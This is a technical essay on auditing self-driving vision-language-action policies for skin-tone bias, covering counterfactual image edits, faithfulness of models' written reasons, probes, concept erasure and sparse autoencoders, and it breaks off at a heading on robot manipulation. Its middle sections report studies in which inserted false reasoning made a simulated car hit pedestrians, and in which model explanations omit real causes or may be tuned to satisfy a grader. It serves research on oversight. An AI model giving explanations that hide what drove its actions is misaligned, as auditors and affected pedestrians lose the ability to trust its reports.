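Lighting and skin tone affect each other, so an auditor cannot test them separately. For example, two patches of skin might have brightness 0.6 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we ignore its colour changes, the Check-Up's night-style edit raises brightness to the power 2.2 and multiplies the result by 0.45, which gives 0.146 and 0.032. The lighter patch was twice as bright as the darker one and is now 4.6 times as bright. The edit also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.027, which is almost as large as the darker patch's new brightness. An edit that should be irrelevant to the driving task therefore hides dark skin more than light skin.

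The auditor should make the swap in both daylight and darkness and compute

(braking delay for dark skin at night) − (braking delay for dark skin by day),

where each delay is relative to light skin in the same light. Real night frames would be better than darkened ones, because headlights and street lamps light a person unevenly.

Most cars have several cameras. Yang and colleagues edited only the front view, so for the VLAs they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian. This excludes pedestrians who appear in two views at once, such as someone near the corner of the car. Editing every view would include these pedestrians, but the repainted person would have to match across views.

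The Check-Up is also an open-loop test, in which the car never moves along its new path. A policy that does not respond to a distant pedestrian in one frame might still brake a second later. In closed-loop tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 often failed to brake for stationary cars, even though it could have stopped comfortably.

### Replaying one crash

Suppose a car brakes late and hits a dark-skinned pedestrian, and investigators obtain the camera recording and the exact version of the policy. They could lighten the pedestrian's skin in the recording and run the policy again to see whether it brakes earlier.

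Auditors would first have to replay the original recording several times. If the policy doesn't brake when the real car did, something is missing from the log, and no edit can be trusted. They would then have to repaint every frame consistently, because skin that flickers between frames would be a new signal to the policy. Video generators are not yet reliable enough to do this without checks. In tests reported in *TrafficImag*, the best of three generators made the requested change to a traffic scene 55% of the time.

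The replay is valid only until the policy's action first differs from the original. After that, the car would have been somewhere else, so the remaining frames show the wrong view. The first difference may still be enough, because investigators can calculate the stopping point or impact speed from it, as in the crossing example.

Following the car further requires rebuilding the scene in a simulator. Cercola and colleagues did this with recorded traffic, without a real crash and without altering any person in the scene. They made a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording stop at a point it had actually passed, so they did not have to add any objects to the images. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. The driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. It never hit the vehicle when the vehicle drove on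 as recorded.

A crash log is also an unusual sample, because investigators chose it for its bad outcome. If the car barely failed to brake in time, many image changes unrelated to skin tone might have made it brake sooner. Investigators could test this with 20 placebo repaints that keep the original skin tone. If skin tone made no difference, there would be a one in 21 chance, about 5%, that the car braked earliest for the lighter version. If the car brakes just as early for several placebos, the lighter skin was probably not the reason it braked sooner.

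If a version with lighter skin passes this test, and passes again when a different editor makes the change, that would be good evidence that the policy's action depended on skin tone in that scene. One scene is enough to meet the definition of dependence. It cannot show how often this happens or whether the policy favours light-skinned people elsewhere, since an erratic policy might do the reverse in another scene. It also cannot distinguish late detection from a planner that treats two detected people differently. If the edit doesn't change the policy's action, the policy may still depend on skin tone in other scenes.

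Investigators would also need the camera images. The logs that EU and German rules require cannot replace them, so the test depends on which images the company chose to keep.

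## Can the policy's own explanation be trusted?

Some driving VLAs write a short reason before they output a path, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." If auditors could rely on these reasons, they could read a policy's criteria in its log instead of repainting pedestrians frame by frame. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) argues that a model that explains itself "can be interrogated, audited, and trusted in ways a black-box planner cannot".

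A policy's written explanation is evidence of its criteria only if the planned path depends on the text and the text includes what caused the path. If the path depends on the text, replacing "stop" with "proceed" makes the car plan to proceed. The text can still omit a cause. If a car brakes late because of a pedestrian's skin tone, a sentence about yielding to a pedestrian describes the scene correctly but leaves out the reason for the delay.

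In some designs, the path cannot depend on the text. AUGUstus writes its explanation after the action, and OmniDrive's planner never receives the text.

### Changing the reason but not the scene

Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* whether the paths planned by four released models depend on the reasons the models write. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated street scenes, and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings. After each model wrote its reason, they edited the text and had the model plan again from the same images with the same random seed.

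They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it in one of three ways. Any new wording might shift the path a little, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is again the average distance between two planned paths. The paraphrase does the same job as a placebo edit to an image. As a yardstick, they blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera effect.

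| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but the largest effect was about 19% of the camera effect.

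That 19% is larger than it sounds, because blanking every camera is an extreme change. Rewriting the stated decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did. By comparison, the car at the crossing travels 1.6 m during a 0.2 s braking delay. But deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it. A false reason can therefore change this model's path, but the model's own reason seems to add little to the information in its other inputs.

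### Text that matches the path without steering it

These distances do not show whether the change in path matched the new text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Uber, tested this with ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. While each model drove on an empty road, the researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text by the same procedure, and the path changed by no more than 2 mm.

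ORION's text and actions agreed well. At low speed, when its text called for acceleration, its action matched 96.5% of the time. But when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 m/s instead of 6.5 m/s. They also found that one text ORION had generated itself shortened its planned path by 0.43 m. The same text shortened the path by 0.42 m when its words were shuffled, and by 0.82 m when every word was replaced with "depicts". ORION's text and actions agree because both respond to the same camera images, and the meaning of the text does not control the action.

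Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of a sentence. A sentence about stopping for a nonexistent pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 m, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. After 5.9 s of simulated driving, the pedestrian sentence had reduced the distance the car travelled by 15 m.

The team then placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted a sentence saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car. Without the inserted sentence, it stopped every time. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real camera images, so CARLA's graphics probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence than it would have on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper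 limits, but expect their directions to be the same on real roads.

*Lost in Fog* also provides evidence of agreement between the explanation and the path, but not of influence. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenes. When Alpamayo-R1's explanation changed, its path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same, so a changed explanation could serve as an alarm. But fog can disturb the text and the path separately, and the researchers describe the link as correlational rather than causal.

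### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with the paths that followed them. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text committed to left or right. On PhysicalAI-AV, it did so in 66 of 74. The rates for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121) were no better than chance. Alpamayo-1.5 had the lowest rate of agreement, even though its path depended most consistently on the meaning of its text.

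Some of the mismatch may come from how direction was measured. The team judged it by how far to the side the path ended, and describes no correction for bends in the road. Without one, a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend would be recorded as moving right. Bends matter most for small moves around obstacles, like those in the published examples from Alpamayo-1.5.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by judging 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand. They considered 100 of the reasons sound, and in 74 of those cases the path matched the stated manoeuvre. Their sample includes many easy cases, such as keeping to the lane, so the figure doesn't refute the coin-toss result for left and right. A mismatch is still worth an auditor's attention, because 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones.

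### Does the text name the real cause?

Yu and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 unsound reasons made a claim the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle as "directly ahead" when it was in the next lane. Such a reason can still correctly explain the policy's action, if the model misjudged the vehicle's lane and braked for it. Checking reasons against the scene therefore does not show whether they give the actual cause of the action.

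Manalu and colleagues erased the object given as the reason in each model's explanation, then ran the model again. The new explanations never cited the missing object, so the text does depend on the images. However, the path did not always follow the newly stated manoeuvre. The team gives examples of this mismatch but does not report how often it occurred.

Their test erased only objects that the text had named, so it could not find a cause that the text had left out. An auditor looking for a hidden criterion has to change something the text does not mention. The skin-tone repaint from the previous section does this, provided the auditor saves the text as well as the path. If the repaint shifts the path more than the placebo does and the text stays the same, the explanation has omitted a cause.

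*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell what matters in a scene at all. Ten driving models and three general-purpose models answered 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (r ≈ −0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions.

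With only 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong link remains possible. A comparison between models also cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its text.

In a separate test, Chembu and colleagues checked whether a model's path depends on its stated reason, using a single scene where a car accelerates through a green light. They inserted five contradictory reasons, including a red light, an approaching pedestrian and a left turn. The paths of Alpamayo-1.5 and another driving model, OpenREAD, barely changed. OpenREAD's paths spread out when the team masked the camera images, but Alpamayo-1.5's did not, even when the team also masked its record of the car's past motion.

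This result conflicts with the two larger studies, in which inserted text changed Alpamayo-1.5's path. A clear view of a green light could explain why the text had no effect with the cameras on, but not with the images masked, so something in the set-up may have kept the text from reaching the planner. The result also comes from only one scene, which is too few to outweigh the hundreds in the larger studies.

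### Where the model learned its reasons

A policy can learn to leave out a cause without anyone intending it. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how models such as GPT-5 wrote explanations for recorded human drives. The labelling model had to find the causes of a decision in the two seconds of video before it. The model also received the next six seconds and the car's path, which showed what the driver had done, but it had no access to the driver's reasons.

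Suppose some of those drivers braked 0.2 s later for dark-skinned pedestrians. The labelling model would describe each case only as a car slowing down for a pedestrian. A policy trained on the drivers' paths and these labels would learn to brake later for dark-skinned pedestrians and to describe this as slowing down for a pedestrian.

### Can developers train the text and the path to agree?

Defenders of written reasons can reply that the weak link between reasons and behaviour is a fault of particular models that training can fix, and there is evidence for this. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward that is 1 when the path matches the stated behaviour under simple rules, and 0 otherwise. With this and other rewards, agreement improved by 37%. *WorkDrive* (2026) uses a similar reward for driving through roadworks.

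The released Alpamayo-R1 did not go through this reward training, while Alpamayo-1.5 did. In VLADriveBench, the sentence about a pedestrian shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by only 0.04 m, compared with 0.35 m for Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the reward training may not explain the whole difference.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step is consistent with the one before, from the camera image to the written reasons to the path. They rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On about 20,000 German scenes, the share of fully consistent outputs rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. With training on path accuracy alone, the share was 43.4%, and the paths were about 4% more accurate.

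Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini accepts. The gain was also small in unfamiliar situations. In 66 scenes with a hazard painted into the image, the new model responded correctly in both text and path in about five (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5.

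Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can write text perfectly consistent with its path and still compute that path in some other way. A reward for agreement between text and action would also not penalize the delay at the crossing, because a car that brakes 0.2 s late still matches the text "slow down for the pedestrian".

Developers can also design a model so that its actions depend on its stated plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a robot model whose movements barely depended on its own planned endpoint. Erasing the endpoint changed the movement by only 0.6% as much as redrawing the model's random noise did. Feeding in the endpoint a different way raised this figure to 42.6%. A cruder method raised it to 348%, but the robot then succeeded in only 15% of its tasks. These results show that a stated plan can steer an action, but they don't show that a stated reason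 will be complete, because an endpoint is a target rather than a reason.

Stronger dependence on the text makes errors in it more dangerous. In the simulator, Alpamayo-1.5 hit pedestrians when false text overrode what its cameras showed. Any bias in how the model describes people could affect its braking in the same way.

### What silence about skin tone is worth

Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a policy's decisions depend on skin tone. The auditor assumes that such a policy would mention skin tone in one explanation out of 100, and that a policy without the dependence would never mention it. One explanation that omits skin tone then lowers that probability from 10% to 9.9%.

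If a biased policy mentions skin tone in one of every 100 explanations, as assumed, it has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% chance of never mentioning it in a thousand. A thousand explanations that omit skin tone would then be strong evidence against bias, but this depends entirely on the assumed rate. If the training explanations never mention skin tone, the policy may never mention it either, whatever it does, and then a million such explanations would provide no more evidence than one. Language models are known to leave out influences on their answers. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which cues that never appeared in the written reasoning shifted answers by up to 36%.

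An explanation that names skin tone is a lead to test, but it doesn't prove that skin tone affected the model's path, because the explanation may cite something that had no effect. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models tend to treat conspicuous but irrelevant things as causes.

The auditor can follow up such a lead with two comparisons in the same scene. Write the path as a(c, x), where c is the text and x the images, and let x′ be the images with the skin repainted and c′ the text without the mention of skin tone. The comparisons are

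a(c, x) with a(c, x′), and a(c, x) with a(c′, x).

If repainting the skin while the text stays fixed changes the path more than a placebo repaint does, the policy responds directly to skin tone in the images. If removing the text's mention of skin tone while the images stay fixed changes the path more than a paraphrase does, the text itself affects where the car goes.

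## Does looking inside a driving network settle the question?

A written reason for a driving decision can leave out a cause, but that cause must still act through the network. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. If a pedestrian's skin tone delays braking, the activations for a dark-skinned pedestrian must differ from those for a light-skinned one, and later layers must respond to the difference. An auditor who has the network's weights can look for this difference and the response to it.

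### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that seem to affect a network's output most. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made such maps for PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turned a camera image into a steering angle. They averaged the activations in each layer, enlarged the top layer's average to fit the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The maps highlighted lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the edge of the road.

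This calculation did not use the steering angle, so the maps alone could not show that these objects affected it. The team tested this by shifting parts of the image sideways. Shifting the highlighted areas changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. This test is stronger evidence than the maps that PilotNet used the highlighted objects.

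Many other heat maps use the gradient ∂a/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output a changes with pixel xᵢ. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. A map of what a network has learned should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, which requires no training.

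*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the answer, Guided Backprop also passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to detectors, so auditors can now check a heat-map method on the type of network they are auditing before relying on it.

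Developers still publish heat maps for driving. *TuringPAI* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to produce maps for a driving VLA, and they highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing. In the 2018 tests, maps made with this method still showed the outline of a bird after several of the network's layers had been given random weights. A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence of how a network makes its decisions.

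Newer methods make the map by intervening on the input images. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University (2026) searched for image regions that reproduce the planned path when kept and change it when removed. The spread of these regions across six cameras helped predict collisions. Given one plan that led to a collision and one that did not, a score based on the maps ranked the colliding plan as riskier 77% of the time.

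The main problem with using a heat map in a bias audit is that it only marks locations in an image, and a pedestrian's skin is in the same location as the pedestrian. A fair policy and one that brakes later for dark skin should both be sensitive to the pixels that show a pedestrian, so their heat maps could look identical.

Heat maps also work badly when the auditor does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays. Heat maps could reveal the tag if the tester already suspected it and used images containing it. They worked less well when the shortcut was a blurred background, and they sometimes suggested a shortcut in models that had none. In a study with 200 participants, no explanation method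 helped people who had not been told about the possible shortcuts. For those who had been told, the only method that helped was one that tests for a concept named in advance, and it helped only with visible shortcuts.

### A feature can be readable and unused

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes

w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations and the auditor fits w and b to labelled examples. If a positive score predicts dark skin in pictures of people the probe was not trained on, the activations contain information about skin tone, or about something that goes with it.

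Finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Many driving networks start from a vision model trained on general images, which has probably learned to represent skin tone. A probe could then read skin tone even if none of the driving layers used it. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes can recover features the task does not require. A flexible probe can also fit noise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, so an auditor should train the same probe on shuffled labels for comparison.

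Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probes can mislead auditors about which layers affect a network's answer. They trained a vision network to count black shapes, then copied activations from one image into the network while it processed another. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' activations recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet copying a single shape's activations could change the answer from one to two.

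A probe that performs well may also combine information the network uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a language model's activations into thousands of features and studied a probe for true and false statements. Only 12 of the 100 features that best matched the probe's weights were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements they had not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changed by removing shared features and 8.5% by removing probe-only ones.

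### Erasing a feature

To test whether a network uses a feature, an auditor can remove it from the activations and see whether the action changes. If u is a direction of length 1 that separates dark from light skin, the simplest edit is

h′ = h − (u·h)u,

which removes the part of h that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. The later layers then compute a path from h′. If braking had been 0.2 s later for dark-skinned pedestrians and the delay disappears, the network was using something that lay along u.

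Removing one direction may leave others that carry the same information. A method called LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can do better than guessing. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the feature. The later layers of a driving network are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use it.

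Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, developed a method that also protects against nonlinear classifiers and measures how much useful information is lost at each stage. Some loss is hard to avoid because, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out, removing a feature perfectly may remove others. At night, for example, removing everything that predicts skin tone might also remove the brightness cues the network needs to detect a person, and the car would then brake differently for reasons unrelated to bias.

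An auditor should also remove random directions of similar size and compare the effects on individual braking times. An overall driving score might barely change even if the removal eliminated a 0.2 s delay for one group.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To use a probe, an auditor must first name the feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once, without anyone having to name features in advance. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a red light. They used SAEs on language models and robot arms before applying them to driving planners.

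In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Manav Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University applied SAEs to a small planner they trained on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It combines these into a list of 384 numbers, proposes 50 five-second paths and chooses the one with the best predicted score.

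The SAE takes those 384 numbers, adjusts them to a standard scale to give x, and computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x, 24)), x̂ = W₂z.

The matrix W₁ produces 384 feature values. TopK keeps the 24 largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. W₂ then uses the remaining features to build x̂, an approximation of the original list x. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since at most 24 features can describe any one frame, the SAE has to learn directions that are useful on their own.

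To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the frames in which it is most active. They can also steer the network, which means changing an internal activation to see whether the action changes. For example, they can raise the feature's value, rebuild the activations and let the planner continue from there.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, both from late 2026, claim that individual neurons are cleaner than researchers had thought, which might make SAEs less necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do. However, all three concern language models rather than driving networks.

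### What the Waymo-trained planner showed

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tended to be active in the same frames. They found four groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of frames, although the grouping did not use the instructions.

The instruction was one of the planner's inputs, so this result shows only that the SAE preserved information already known to be there. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that 78–89% of the frames were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been 78–89% accurate.

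The camera image influenced the features less than the other inputs did. When the team recombined images, instructions and past motion, instructions and motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features. Any feature for a pedestrian's appearance would have to be part of the remaining third.

The team looked for features that respond to the image by editing 615 frames and keeping the other inputs fixed. They turned 193 green lights red and added 145 pedestrians, among other changes. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping, and a small set of features changed sharply. None of the edits altered a pedestrian's appearance. Some edits went wrong, including one that added a stop sign but also deleted several parked cars.

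Steering worked well for some features. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 test frames, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. This shows that the planner's later layers respond to that direction, at least when an experimenter raises it.

The team also tested whether the features that respond to a red light or a pedestrian are the ones that make the car brake. For each of the most responsive features, they compared how the feature changed after an edit with how braking changed when they raised the feature directly. The direction matched in only 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3% (0.172²) of the variation in its effect on braking.

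They also tried to predict what steering a feature would do by checking whether the feature tended to be active when the car braked, turned or moved sideways with the network unedited.

| Basis for the prediction | Effect of steering | Direction correct | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to image edits | Braking | 61% | 0.17 |
| Activity in unedited frames | Braking | 57% | 0.43 |
| Activity in unedited frames | Sideways movement | 60% | 0.69 |
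| Activity in unedited frames | Curvature of the path | 40% | −0.29 |

Several things could weaken the link. A real red light changes many features together, and the planner may respond to the combination, but the team raised only one feature at a time. They also measured steering in the frames where each feature was most active, which were not generally the frames they edited. Imperfect edits would add noise.

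An auditor cannot infer how a feature affects braking from how it responds to an image. Suppose one feature rises whenever a pedestrian has dark skin. If the same 61% held for skin tone, an auditor who guessed from that response whether the feature makes the car brake more or less would be wrong about four times in ten. The auditor has to measure the braking, preferably in the same frames and with all the affected features changed together.

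### Searching for a skin-tone feature

No published study appears to have searched a driving network for a skin-tone feature, but an auditor could combine these methods to do so. The auditor would start with the pairs of light and dark repaints described earlier and their placebos, run the policy on every frame, and save the activations at several layers.

Next, the auditor trains a probe on half of the pairs and tests it on the other half, which shows different people. The probe should also work on real, unedited pedestrians, since a probe trained only on repaints may learn to recognise traces of the image editor. The probe supplies a candidate direction u.

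The auditor then runs the policy on the dark-toned frame but gives it the light-toned frame's value along u:

h′ = h_dark + (u·h_light − u·h_dark)u.

Everything else in the activations stays as it was. The auditor then compares braking times. In an invented example, the policy brakes 0.20 s later for the dark version of each pedestrian than for the light version, but only 0.06 s later after the swap. Swapping along u therefore removes (0.20 − 0.06)/0.20 = 70% of the delay. The auditor has good evidence of a mechanism if swaps along random directions leave the delay at about 0.20 s and the reverse swap makes the car brake later for the light version.

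The same approach can help separate late detection from different treatment, which is hard in an end-to-end network. The auditor trains another probe to read whether someone is crossing and runs it on successive frames. If the probe's signal rises 0.2 s later for the dark version, the network probably detects that person late. If the signal rises at the same time for both versions but braking still differs, the cause probably lies after detection. Before drawing either conclusion, the auditor would have to show by intervention that the policy uses this signal, since the probe might be reading an unused copy.

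### How the search can go wrong

The network may spread its representation of skin tone over many directions. Suppose a 0.2 s delay in braking comes equally from 20 SAE features. Changing one of them would move the start of braking by only 0.01 s, or 8 cm at 8 m/s, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise. An SAE with more features does not necessarily help.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried several dictionary sizes on a planner called GTRS. With 256 features, single features had an average correlation of 0.85 with the car's speed, acceleration and route command. With 1,024 features of the same kind, the figure fell to 0.76–0.80 because the information was spread across more features.

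An SAE can also miss a feature altogether. It is trained to minimize its average error in rebuilding the activations, and leaving out a direction that matters in only a few frames adds little to that error. In the GTRS study, the 256-feature SAE preserved 99.5% of the variation in the activations, but putting its rebuilt activations into the planner lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497. The missing 0.5% therefore affected the driving, and it could include a feature for the skin tone of nearby pedestrians.

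Researchers may then discard rare features that the SAE did find. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 features out of the grouping because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of frames, too few for reliable correlations. That was sensible for finding common driving patterns, but a feature that responds only to dark-skinned pedestrians close to the car could easily be that rare.

The feature that affects braking may be a proxy. GTRS gives each candidate path a separate score for obeying traffic lights, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature for a car close ahead influenced that score. They attribute this to the training data, in which a car close ahead often coincides with a junction or a traffic light. Similarly, an auditor might find a skin-tone feature in a policy whose braking depends on a style of coat instead. Erasing the skin-tone feature would then not change the braking,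 and the auditor would have to repeat the search with clothing features.

A feature that appears to represent skin tone may also represent something broader. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead that differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour, so a feature can combine an object with its appearance. If u changes just as much when the auditor darkens a bollard of the same size, it probably represents brightness. The policy would still treat people differently by skin tone, though not through a learned association with people.

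The intervention can produce misleading results if it pushes activations outside their normal range. Later layers were not trained on such values, so a sudden stop might result more from the size of the push than from the feature. Swapping in a value from a real frame is safer than raising a feature to an arbitrary level, although a light-skin value combined with the rest of a dark-skin frame may still be new to the network. Tiwari and colleagues accepted an effect only if the model still gave a valid answer. An auditor of a driving policy could also check that the car still keeps to its lane and that swaps between two people of the same skin tone change nothing.

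Even when changing a feature changes the driving, the result doesn't always show what the feature does. Motzkus and Bernhard set three GTRS features to zero and raised the driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, mainly because the car stayed on the road more reliably, though it also made less progress. They don't describe zeroing three random features for comparison, so other changes that make the planner more cautious might produce part of the same gain.

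### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

One good example is enough to show that a policy uses a skin-tone feature. The auditor can publish the direction, the frames and the size of the swap so that the manufacturer can repeat the test. If changing that direction alone moves the braking point, and the control changes don't, other explanations are hard to defend. The manufacturer can also recheck the finding after retraining, although the retrained network may represent skin tone along a different direction.

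To show that no such feature exists, an auditor would have to rule it out in every layer, every combination of directions and every scene. An auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Panda and colleagues traced how erasing objects from a scene affected Alpamayo 1, in which a language model passes information about the scene to a separate path generator. They measured the change at the last position in the language model's sequence, where they expected the handoff to happen. In about 17% of removals, that change was below its median, but the effect on the path's accuracy was above its own median. Some of these cases may be random variation between runs. The rest suggest that information reached the path generator by another route.

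An auditor cannot dismiss a difference between the network's activations for two people just because it is tiny. By the team's measure, the path generator amplified the differences it received by a median of 47 to 106 times, depending on the type of object.

A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a policy uses skin tone, and that the search finds this feature in 40% of policies that use it and raises a false alarm in 2% of those that do not. A positive result raises the probability from 10% to 69%, while a negative result lowers it only to 6.4%. If a swap test on images has already shown that braking depends on skin tone, a failed search inside the network does not refute that.

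An auditor can make a negative result more informative by measuring how often the search succeeds. One way, based on the planted shortcuts in the 2022 study of image classifiers, is for the manufacturer to train several copies of the policy, each to brake late for a harmless feature such as a yellow coat. A team that doesn't know which feature was planted then tries to find it. If the team finds nine out of ten planted features, and would do as well for skin tone, a negative result would lower the probability in the example from 10% to 1.1%.

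Planted features may be easier to find than those a network picks up from ordinary driving data, because the training that plants them is deliberate and consistent. The auditor should therefore also plant weak and rare ones, such as a 0.2 s delay that occurs only at night. Even a perfect score on these tests would leave some features and scenes untested, and only a formal proof could cover those.

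## What has been found in robot manipulation?

A forbidden feature can affect a robot arm in more ways than it can affect a car. The feature may be a trait of the person the arm serves, for example if the arm hands some people a cup more slowly than others. It may be a trait of an object's owner, for example if the arm handles a wheelchair or a prayer rug less carefully than other things. It may also be present in the wording of a request, since a name, a dialect or a language learner's grammar can reveal who is asking.

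Robot arms are easier to test than cars because an auditor can reset the objects and try again, and a failed trial usually does little damage. By the formula used for staged crossings, distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 trials per group, or less than seven hours in total at one trial a minute. Distinguishing 90% from 89% takes nearly 15,000 per group, which is still feasible in simulation. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 trials, most of them simulated.

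### Blocks with faces

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022), an early audit of a robot's physical choices, tested a published method in which a simulated arm chose objects with the help of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. The researchers gave the arm blocks with photographs of faces on them and commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". A face cannot show whether someone is a criminal, so the arm should have left the blocks alone. In one example, it packed a Black man's picture first and a White man's second.

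Over many trials, the robot arm's choices followed stereotypes of race and gender. It chose women less often than men when asked for a doctor, and was less likely to identify Black people as "human". Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have done better on key tasks.

The test's main strength is that the command gives no legitimate reason to prefer one face, so a consistent difference between groups is hard to defend. But the word "criminal" invites a stereotype, so the result does not show that the same arm would treat people differently when told only to pack the blocks. CLIP-based methods are also older than today's VLAs, so the result may not apply to current systems.

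### Robots that ask a language model

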